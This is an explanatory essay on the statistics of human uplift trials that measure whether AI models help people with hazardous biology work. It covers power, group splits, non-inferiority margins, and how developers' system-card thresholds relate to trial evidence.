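A confidence interval is a better guide to what a finished trial found than a power calculation, which can't show whether the data are compatible with a given effect because it doesn't use the AI group's results. With a base rate of 6.6%, an odds ratio of 3 means a risk ratio of 2.65, which is just outside the trial's published interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The power calculation is still useful to anyone planning the next trial, who has to guess a base rate anyway and can repeat the calculation for several.

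### Splitting participants between the groups

Most trials put equal numbers of people in each group, but this isn't always the best split when researchers expect no successes in the control group. Write r for the AI group's share of all participants. If AI makes no difference, each success lands in the AI group with probability of about r, so the one-sided P value when all k successes are in that group is about

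r^k

With equal groups, r, the AI group's share of participants, is 1/2, and significance at the 5% level requires five successes, all in the AI group. With twice as many people in the AI group as in the control group, r is 2/3 and it requires eight. With twice as many people in the control group, r is 1/3 and it requires three.

A smaller AI group also produces fewer successes, so the team has to weigh the two effects against each other. The table shows this trade-off for 153 people, using Fisher's test.

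| People with AI, without AI | Successes needed against none | Power if 5% succeed with AI and nobody without | Upper bound on the AI group's rate if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51, 102 | 3 | 47% | 5.7% |
| 77, 76 | 5 | 34% | 3.8% |
| 102, 51 | 8 | 14% | 2.9% |
| 153, 0 | no comparison | none | 1.9% |

Extra controls improve the chance of detecting uplift even if the control rate isn't exactly zero. If 1% of people can succeed without AI, power is about 29% with twice as many controls and 19% with equal groups.

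The upper bound on the AI group's own rate, by contrast, depends only on how many participants have AI, so the best design for lowering it has no control group. A team should put most participants in the AI group if it mainly wants to show that few people can succeed even with AI, but should consider having more controls if it mainly wants to know whether AI makes any difference. Equal groups are a reasonable compromise if the trial has to answer both questions.

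Small changes in the split can have large effects on power. Moving four people from the AI group to the control group, for a split of 73 and 80, reduces the number of successes needed for a significant result from five to four, because the P value for four successes against none drops to 0.0496. Power then rises from 34% to 50%. This gain comes from the whole-number steps in Fisher's test, since moving four people adds almost no information. A team could get a similar benefit with equal groups by choosing one of the less cautious tests in advance.

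### Easier tasks and longer trials

More participants succeed at an easier task, so the trial can be much smaller. Detecting a doubling in the success rate takes about 2,500 people per group if the rate starts at 1%, but 214 if it starts at 10%. However, success at an easier task is weaker evidence about the harm that concerns researchers.

The 2025 trial was already easier than a real project because Hong and colleagues left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and supplied ready-made DNA fragments for the assembly task. They caution that the results don't show whether participants could run a whole project without more expertise or resources. Simplifying the task further would have produced more successes but made the trial even less like a real project.

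Giving people more time is often a better option because it leaves the task unchanged. Hong and colleagues suggest longer trials, as well as larger pilots to estimate the base rate. However, a longer trial gives people more time to drop out, and the AI available to them may change. In one trial, the AI group gained access to a new OpenAI model on 7 August 2025 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. Its results therefore reflect different models at different stages of the work. A team can prevent this by fixing the models at the start, but those models may be out of date by the end of a long trial.

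A larger pilot can also misestimate the base rate. If the true rate is 5%, a pilot of 20 people working without AI has a 36% chance of recording no successes and a 26% chance of recording at least two, which would suggest a rate of 10% or more. A pilot is more useful for finding practical problems, such as a success threshold that even trained staff can't reach with the materials provided.

### Choosing who takes part

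Recruiting more skilled participants would also produce more successes, but the trial would then measure uplift for a different group. The result might be more relevant to some threats, but it wouldn't show whether AI lets a complete beginner do the same work.

METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run than trials with novices. Expert teams are harder to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established protocol, and research that could be misused needs closer oversight.

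One compromise is to randomize people only after they have passed a basic test. In the 2025 trial, 12% of the control participants who passed cell culture (5 of 42) completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the whole control group. If the team had made everyone pass cell culture before assigning groups, the base rate might have been nearly twice as high. But the trial could not then have measured AI's effect on cell culture, where the evidence of benefit was strongest.

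A trial with a wide range of participants could in principle show how uplift varies with skill. Hong and colleagues tested this in cell culture and found no significant evidence that AI's effect depended on earlier biology experience (P = 0.27). This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't vary with experience, because detecting a difference in effect between two equal halves of the participants takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. The comparison would be nearly useless for an outcome rarer than success in cell culture.

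Participants' skill with AI can also affect how many succeed. Everyone in the 2025 trial had four hours of training in using chatbots, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Photographs of cells or equipment can help a model find a problem. Hong and colleagues suggest more training in future trials. This could raise success in the AI group without making the task easier, but the result would apply to people with that training.

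### Using scores instead of pass or fail

A continuous outcome, such as a score or the time taken, uses information from every participant, so a trial can be much smaller. If d is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × 8.56 / d²

Suppose each person's ability to do a task follows a bell curve, and only the top 1% can complete it without AI. If AI raises everyone's ability by 0.45 standard deviations, 3% can complete it. A trial needs 835 people per group to detect that change by counting successes, but about 87 per group to detect it by comparing ability scores.

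This tenfold saving depends on AI helping everyone equally, so scores are best as a supplement to final success.

### Stopping after a set number of successes

A team that can't guess the base rate could keep recruiting until it has recorded a set number of successes. The trial's power then no longer depends on the base rate, but its size and cost do. For example, a trial might need 34 successes to detect a tripling. With true rates of 1% and 3%, recording that many would take about 1,700 people on average, so the team also needs to set a maximum size.

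The stopping rule changes the confidence limits for a single group. Suppose researchers recruit one person at a time and stop at the third success, which comes from the 77th person. The last person must be a success, because otherwise the trial would have continued. The upper bound therefore uses the other 76 people and two successes:

P(2 or fewer successes among 76 people) = 0.05

If a trial stops at its third success, and that success is the 77th person recruited, the upper limit on the success rate is 8.1%, compared with 9.8% if the team had planned for 77 people from the start. The lower limit doesn't change. The usual unbiased estimate of the rate leaves out the final success, so it is 2/76, or 2.6%, instead of 3/77, or 3.9%. If the trial reaches its maximum size before the third success, the ordinary limits for a fixed sample size apply to the people recruited.

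This design suits short tasks better than an eight-week laboratory course in which everyone starts together. A laboratory team could recruit in batches and decide after each one whether to continue, but testing for uplift after every batch increases the risk of a false positive. With two equal batches and a z-test at the 5% level after each, the overall false-positive rate is about 8%. Testing at the 2.5% level each time keeps it below 5%.

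### Comparing a new model with an older one

As people come to rely on AI, researchers may struggle to find participants willing to work without it. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more software developers than before declined to join an experiment because they did not want to work without AI. Their absence probably made AI's benefit look smaller than it was. The team had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged others. According to METR (2026), the experiment is probably missing the most active users of AI, and this problem will grow as AI improves.

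The 2025 laboratory trial excluded people who refused random assignment, so a similar selection was possible. But there was no sign that controls left because they had no AI, since 12 of 76 people in the control group failed to meet the attendance requirement, compared with 13 of 77 in the AI group.

If the control group uses an older model, no one has to work without AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), an informal research note from November, describes a pilot of this design. Researchers randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, which METR reports as a 1.8-fold speed-up.

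This design has some advantages when success is rare. The outcome in METR's pilot was continuous, so every participant contributed to the comparison. Even with a pass-or-fail outcome, an older model that helps people would raise the control group's success rate. Comparing a new model with an older one also suits decisions about whether to release the new model, because anyone planning harm could already be using an older one.

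But this design, like Reflection's comparison of Beam with Kimi K3, can't show how much either model helps compared with having no AI. If both models triple the success rate, the trial will show no difference between them, just as it would if neither helped.

Researchers could estimate the new model's advantage over no AI by adding its advantage over the old model to the old model's advantage over no AI in an earlier trial. This assumes that the old model helps as much in the new trial as it did in the earlier one, although the participants and the task may have changed. The estimate also combines the uncertainty from both trials. If the two differences have equally wide intervals, the interval for their sum is about 1.4 times as wide.

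Small improvements can also add up without any single trial detecting them. If five successive models each make success 1.5 times as likely as the one before, the last will make it 7.6 times as likely as the original comparator did. Including the same older model in every trial would reveal this, as would occasionally including a group without AI.

A speed-up doesn't show how much the success rate changed. METR's pilot used a single research task on which everyone could make some progress, so its result can't be converted into a risk difference for a rare success.

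### What to fix in advance

When only a few people succeed, small changes in how outcomes are defined or analyzed can reverse a result, so researchers should register these rules before the trial starts. They should specify exactly what counts as an event, which measure is the headline result, and how to calculate its uncertainty interval. The rules should also cover what to do if one or both groups have no successes, how to treat dropouts, and whether anyone may look at the results early.

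Hong and colleagues registered the trial before participants started work. They registered a separate analysis plan after the trial began, but before the analysts knew which participants had used AI. Between the two registrations, they replaced a one-sided z-test with Fisher's exact test because too few people had succeeded for the z-test to be reliable.

The change did not affect the conclusion, because the z-test gives a P value of 0.64 and Fisher's test gives 0.76. It would have mattered a great deal in the invented trial, where 3 successes out of 77 against 0 out of 76 give 0.041 with the z-test and 0.125 with Fisher's test. The change was still legitimate in the 2025 trial because the team could see that successes were scarce but not which group they came from. The team could have avoided changing the test by registering one that works for any count.

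Hong and colleagues also lowered the threshold for success at virus production from 100 billion to 20 billion copies of the viral genome per millilitre. They explain that participants had received only small volumes of the DNA they needed, and that the new threshold was set to match what staff could achieve. They made the change after the trial had ended but, again, before they knew who had used AI.

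The team did not know who was in which group, so it could not choose a threshold that favoured one of them. But lowering a threshold can change the estimated uplift, for example if more people in one group fell between the old value and the new one. If a trial's definition of success changes, the report should therefore give the counts under both definitions.

Two earlier changes were less worrying. Before anyone had submitted a sample, the team reduced the amount of DNA required for the assembly task from 5 to 1 microgram, to suit the capacity of the purification kits. On the second day, after few people had passed the pipetting test, the team let people move on with a less accurate result. They also let anyone still failing on day 10 move on to the next tasks. Otherwise, this preliminary test could have kept many participants from attempting the core tasks.

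A plan for low counts can be short. The table shows one for a trial with equal groups.

| Successes recorded | Absolute result | Relative result | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some in both groups | Risk difference with 95% Newcombe interval | Risk ratio with 95% Koopman interval | One-sided Fisher |
| Some with AI, none without | Risk difference with 95% Newcombe interval | One-sided 95% lower bound only | One-sided Fisher |
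| None with AI, some without | Exact upper bound on the AI group's rate | One-sided 95% upper bound only | One-sided Fisher |
| None in either group | Exact upper bound on the AI group's rate | None | None |

A team could choose a more powerful test than Fisher's or a different interval, as long as the plan names it.

### Cost and frequency

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, according to METR, or about $12,400 per participant and $211,000 for each of the nine people who completed the core sequence. For comparison, METR gives the development costs of two leading sets of biology test questions, the Virology Capabilities Test at an estimated $0.4 million and LAB-Bench at $2.9 million. Developers can reuse the questions on every new model at little cost, but METR points out that within months models often score too high for the questions to remain useful.

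Detecting a rise from 1% to 3% would take 1,670 people, almost 11 times as many as the 2025 trial enrolled. If every cost grew in proportion, the larger trial would cost about $21 million. METR says most of the 2025 trial's costs were fixed, which suggests a total below about $11 million, although a trial that large would probably need more laboratories and staff.

METR sees a lack of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than a lack of money, since four people spent more than a year on the 2025 trial. It also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once a team has recruited participants. But each extra group leaves fewer people in the others. If 153 people were split equally into three groups (two models and a control) instead of two, the upper bound on a model's success rate when no one using it succeeds would rise from 3.8% to 5.7%.

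Laboratory trials are too slow to run before every release, because developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its launch. METR has published one author's personal proposal to run perhaps two in-depth trials a year, each testing several models. Developers would still use quicker tests for each release, and the trials would show how well those tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

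The proposal depends on being able to reverse a release. If a trial finds a problem after launch, a developer can strengthen the safeguards on a model it controls, but it can't take back published weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model. Even for models that developers control, two trials a year of the 2025 size would enroll 306 people a year, so recruiting enough to detect a rise from 1% to 3% would take more than five years.

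## Finding no uplift and ruling uplift out

A trial can find no significant uplift without showing that uplift is small. If nobody in either group succeeds, the P value is 1 however few people took part, so a high P value isn't evidence of safety. A ten-person trial with no successes would have a higher P value than the 2025 laboratory trial with 153 people, even though it would be weaker evidence that uplift is small.

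### Three claims and the limits they need

To say that uplift is small, researchers need a margin, which is the largest uplift they would treat as unimportant. They have to fix it before they see the data. The interval for the risk difference can then support three claims:

- "Uplift exists" needs a lower limit above zero.
- "Uplift is below the margin" needs an upper limit below the margin.
- "We cannot tell" is the right conclusion when the interval meets neither condition.

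The first two can both be true. With a margin of 5 points, an interval from 1 to 3 points would show that AI helps, but too little to matter. The table applies two margins to results from the 2025 trial and to several invented results.

| Successes with AI, without AI | 95% Newcombe interval | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5, 0 of 5 | −43 to 43 points | cannot tell | cannot tell |
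| 4 of 77, 5 of 76 (2025 trial) | −9.9 to 6.9 points | cannot tell | below the margin |
| 3 of 77, 0 of 76 | −1.6 to 10.8 points | cannot tell | below the margin |
| 0 of 77, 0 of 76 | −4.8 to 4.8 points | below the margin | below the margin |
| 6 of 77, 0 of 76 | 1.4 to 16.0 points | uplift exists | uplift exists |

In the second and third rows, the conclusion depends on the margin. A team that chose its margin after seeing the results could always pick one just above the upper limit and claim to have ruled out important uplift.

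### Who bears the burden of proof

The usual test of uplift is a superiority test. It starts from the assumption that AI makes no difference, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks AI is dangerous. If the trial is too small to provide that proof, the assumption is not rejected and the model looks safe.

A non-inferiority test starts from the opposite assumption, that uplift is at least as large as the margin, and the developer has to produce evidence against it. Medical researchers use such tests to show that a new drug is no more than a set amount worse than an existing one. In an uplift trial, "worse" means that more people succeed. At the one-sided 5% level, the developer passes if the upper end of the 90% confidence interval for uplift is below the margin.

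An equivalence test also requires the lower end of the confidence interval to be above minus the margin. The 90% interval in the 2025 trial runs from −8.3 to 5.4 points. With a margin of 7 points, the trial would pass a non-inferiority test but fail an equivalence test, because AI might have lowered the success rate by more than 7 points. A safety team rarely needs to rule that out, so non-inferiority is usually the right test.

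Putting the burden of proof on the developer makes sense when a wrong all-clear could do great harm, but ruling out uplift above a small margin requires a very large trial. The sample size formula for detecting uplift also works for ruling it out if you replace the true difference with the margin minus the true uplift. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with or without AI, and the team wants a 90% chance of passing.

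| Margin | People per group |
|---|---|
| 15 points | about 47 |
| 10 points | about 106 |
| 5 points | about 420 |
| 1 point | about 10,600 |

These sample sizes assume that AI has no effect. If AI added 2 points, ruling out an increase of 5 points would take about 1,330 people per group. A developer with a harmless model would therefore usually fail a strict test because it had too few participants. Failing only prevents the developer from claiming that it ruled out uplift of that size, and it could still release the model with safeguards.

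Changing the burden of proof also changes which mistakes are dangerous. If participants lose interest, or people in the control group secretly use AI, the two groups tend to become more alike. This makes uplift harder to prove in a superiority test, but it makes it easier for a developer to rule out meaningful uplift in a non-inferiority test.

Counting dropouts as failures can have the same effect. When Hong and colleagues did this in the 2025 trial, the upper limit on uplift was 6.9 points, compared with 8.2 among people who met the attendance requirement. A claim that uplift is below some margin should hold both for all participants and for those who met the requirement.

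A trial can pass even more easily if nobody can do the task. If none of 299 people succeed with AI, the upper bound on uplift is 1 percentage point, even if they failed because an instrument was broken or the deadline was too short for any expert. A non-inferiority trial therefore needs evidence that success was possible. The 2025 trial has some, since five people succeeded without AI and the team matched the threshold for virus production to what its own staff could achieve. Such evidence is even more important when nobody succeeds in either group. One way to get it is to have a few trained people attempt the task under the same conditions.

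### What the 2025 trial rules out

Hong and colleagues designed a superiority trial and did not name a margin, so readers have to choose one. One candidate is 15 percentage points, which is both METR's example of a larger uplift and the gap between the two median forecasts made before the trial. The upper limit of 6.9 points rules out an uplift that large, and also the 21.6-point uplift the team assumed when planning the trial.

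The same data can't rule out a doubling of the success rate. The 95% interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, and even the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.2. This doesn't conflict with the result for the absolute difference. Only about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, so a doubling adds 6.6 points, which is just inside the interval for the difference. A trial can therefore rule out a large absolute uplift without ruling out a relative uplift that many people would call large.

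Hong and colleagues describe their results as "excluding effects over 2.6X" for average uplift on a task. This figure comes from a different calculation, although both intervals happen to end at the same number.

| | Interval for the core sequence | Interval for a "typical" task |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| 95% interval | 0.24 to 2.62 | 0.74 to 2.62 |
| Outcome | all three core tasks | one hypothetical task |
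| Data | nine successes | 279 successes on five tasks |
| Method | confidence interval from the counts | credible interval from a model and its priors |
| When planned | outcome registered in advance | after low completion rates became clear |

The limit for a typical task doesn't carry over to a whole project. The 2.6 figure is the upper end of the interval, not a margin that the trial passed. It would be more accurate to say that, under the model, an effect above 2.62 on a similar task has a probability of about 2.5%. Elsewhere in the paper, Hong and colleagues more carefully describe the interval as "likely ruling out" larger effects.

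### From one person to a thousand attempts

If none of 76 people succeed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is 3.9%. At that rate, 1,000 attempts by similar people would produce an expected 39 successes, where an attempt is one person's whole effort, such as eight weeks in a laboratory. The chance of at least one success would be 33% in ten attempts and 98% in a hundred.

By the rule of three, when nobody in a group of n succeeds,

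upper bound on expected successes ≈ 3 × attempts / n

To bring this below one, a trial needs about three times as many participants as there will be attempts in the real world. The limits on uplift also scale with the number of attempts. The 2025 trial's interval ranges from 99 fewer to 69 more successes per thousand attempts. With a margin of 15 percentage points, almost 150 extra successes per thousand attempts would count as unimportant.

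A better way to choose a margin is to work backwards from the harm:

margin = tolerable number of extra successes / number of attempts

Suppose a government expects 20 serious attempts a year and would tolerate one extra success per decade, or 0.1 a year. The margin is then 0.1/20, or half a percentage point. A trial could rule out an increase that large if none of about 600 people succeeded with AI. If 6.6% of people could succeed with or without AI, the trial would need about 42,000 people per group.

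The expected success rate is lower than the 3.9% upper bound. With a uniform prior, the average success rate after 0 of 76 is 1.3%, or 13 expected successes per thousand attempts. There may also be far fewer than a thousand attempts, and someone who can do the laboratory work may fail at a later stage. These are reasons to estimate the number of attempts and the chance of failing later, and to publish both estimates alongside the margin, but they don't justify treating 3.9% as negligible.

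### From paid volunteers to malicious actors

An interval accounts for the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, but not for how those people differ from someone planning an attack. METR acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether trials like this overstate or understate real effects.

A trial could overstate the danger because researchers supply things an attacker would have to find. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, point out that providing a ready-made laboratory removes a possible bottleneck. They quote virology experts who say suitable laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The AI group in the 2025 trial also used models without safety classifiers, something an ordinary customer could not do.

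If only one attacker in ten could obtain a laboratory, and AI didn't affect who could, an uplift of 6.9 percentage points in the trial would become 0.69 points among all attackers, and the risk ratio would stay the same. But AI might also help attackers obtain a laboratory. Suppose it raises the share who obtain one from 10% to 15%, and 6% of those people then succeed with or without AI. Overall success rises from 0.6% to 0.9%, a ratio of 1.5, although a trial of the laboratory work alone would correctly show no uplift.

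A trial could also understate the danger for several reasons. Ho and Berg note that real attackers may have more time, motivation and persistence than study participants. Hong and colleagues paid people by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol, and stopped everyone from seeking outside help. METR adds that the trial measured a model's ability combined with participants' skill at using it, and that other developers may take months to build tools that make a model more useful.

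An online study by Zhang and colleagues supports the concern about skill. AI models working alone often scored higher than novices with AI, so the novices were not getting as much help from the models as they could have. Even so, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets of tasks that allowed a comparison.

In the 2025 trial, though, heavier use of AI did not clearly help. For each standard deviation of extra use, the odds of success at cell culture were 1.39 times as high, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, so this result is also inconclusive. People who were struggling may have asked the models more questions, which could hide a benefit. Both groups said YouTube was more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video shows hand movements that text can't easily describe.

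The largest difference between a trial and a real attack may be who takes part. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists in its weapons programme, and the FBI attributed the 2001 anthrax letters to a senior researcher at a US Army laboratory. A trial with novices provides almost no evidence about how much AI would help trained scientists. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

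These reasons point in both directions, but nobody has measured most of them, so a report can't assume they cancel out. It can show how its conclusion would change under stated assumptions, such as one attacker in ten having a laboratory. It should present the result as a scenario, not a confidence interval.

### How developers turn small trials into decisions

Few developers other than Anthropic have published a human trial whose result could be compared with a margin. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists none for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Ho and Berg estimate that automatically graded questions made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These questions are given to a model without a control group, so its score can't provide an interval for uplift.

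Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has the clearest numerical thresholds. Besides the fivefold threshold for significant additional risk, Anthropic judged that uplift of up to 2.8 times would keep risk acceptable. This lower figure works like a margin, and the ratios of average scores for both models were below it.

Anthropic gave no intervals for these ratios. It reported a "±" value with each average score (13 points for the control and Opus 4 groups, 11 for Sonnet 4) but didn't explain in its account of the trial what the "±" means. The table shows approximate 95% intervals under three common meanings, assuming nine people per group where the calculation depends on group size.

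| Meaning of "±" | Sonnet 4 (ratio 1.70) | Opus 4 (ratio 2.53) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of individual scores | 1.2 to 2.5 | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| 95% margin of error | 0.95 to 3.0 | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| Standard error of the average | 0.5 to 5.3 | 0.8 to 7.6 |

For Opus 4, the upper limit is above 2.8 under every interpretation, so the trial could not rule out uplift above the margin. Anthropic reached the same conclusion without an interval, judging 2.53 too close to the threshold, and released Opus 4 with stronger safeguards as a precaution. Like a non-inferiority test, this approach assumed that uplift could exceed the margin until the evidence showed otherwise.

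For Sonnet 4, the upper limit is below 2.8 only under the first meaning. Anthropic concluded that the model did not need the stronger safeguards, partly because of other evidence such as tests by outside experts. But it disclosed that the trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably less capable, which is another reason not to treat 1.70 as an upper limit.

Ho and Berg object that readers can't tell where the two thresholds came from, and that a fivefold increase from a control score of 25% is impossible unless scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic's alternative threshold for significant risk, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, is also hard to interpret. If it means a difference between average scores, the AI-assisted group would need to average 105%. Ho and Berg still think Anthropic was largely justified in adding safeguards to Opus 4, because the available evidence could not rule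 out the risk.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two of its more recent thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, both qualitative. A model crosses CB-1 if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons. It crosses CB-2 if it can substitute for the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. Anthropic says it is hard to be fully confident about whether Mythos 5.1 crosses CB-1, so it applies the safeguards. It concludes that the model does not cross CB-2.

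The evidence on CB-2 includes expert ratings of how much the model helped, on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. The median rating from biology experts was 2. Two chemistry experts rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic reports that no expert has given any model a 4. With no 4s among the three chemistry experts' ratings, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the share of similar experts who would give a 4 is 63%. The chemistry experts' written reasons may be persuasive, but their three ratings are very weak evidence on their own.

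In another exercise, five biologists, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included specialists in plant disease and three did not. Graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and Anthropic took this as a sign that the model largely closes the gap in expertise. But with only five teams, even a ranking with both specialist teams on top would occur by chance one time in ten. Failing to find a difference therefore doesn't show that the teams were equivalent, and treating them as equivalent may overstate the model's ability.

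Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure uplift directly. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model, but people may be poor judges of this. During the 2025 trial, people in the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people who had AI became less convinced that it did.

Outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 evidence agreed in September 2026 that the model probably does not cross CB-2. They objected mainly that the decision depends too heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts. They also argued that one automated RNA-design test may have given the model too small a computing budget. If so, the score would understate what the model can do, just as an impossible deadline would understate what participants can do in a human trial. They also criticised Anthropic for not disclosing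 any independent assessment of the model's chemical and biological capabilities.

The judgement had already become difficult with the previous model. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic calls its decision on CB-2 "much less clear" than for earlier models and says that the version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic added protections despite judging that the model had not crossed CB-2. It proposes intermediate warning levels based on whether a model removes particular bottlenecks. Like other intermediate outcomes, the removal of a bottleneck could be measured more precisely in a trial than completed projects, but a developer would still need evidence that removing it leads to completed projects.

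Without a numerical threshold, outsiders can't check whether a trial was large enough to support the decision. A threshold defined in words can cover evidence that no single number captures, and Anthropic's caution about CB-1 doesn't depend on a precise measurement. A developer could keep the broad definition and also state, before each trial, which upper limit would be reassuring and which lower limit would trigger new safeguards. METR advises companies to think about these triggers early, because safeguards can take months to build.

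### A results paragraph for the invented trial

Suppose the team behind the invented trial had registered a margin of 5 percentage points and planned to judge it by a 95% Newcombe interval. Its results paragraph could read:

> Of the 77 people with AI, 3 completed the task (3.9%; two-sided 95% Wilson interval 1.3% to 10.8%). Of the 76 people with only the internet, none did (0%; 0% to 4.8%). The risk difference was 3.9 percentage points (two-sided 95% Newcombe interval −1.6 to 10.8). The risk ratio has no finite estimate, but its one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.58 by the exact conditional method. The one-sided Fisher P value is 0.125. The interval for the difference includes both zero and the registered margin of 5 points, so the trial neither shows that AI provided uplift nor rules out uplift above the margin. These results apply to novices working alone for eight weeks with the models tested.

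If the team had registered a margin of 15 points, it would instead conclude, "The trial does not show that AI provided uplift, but it rules out uplift of 15 points or more for people and conditions like these." If it had not registered a margin, it should report the interval and let readers compare it with their own margins.
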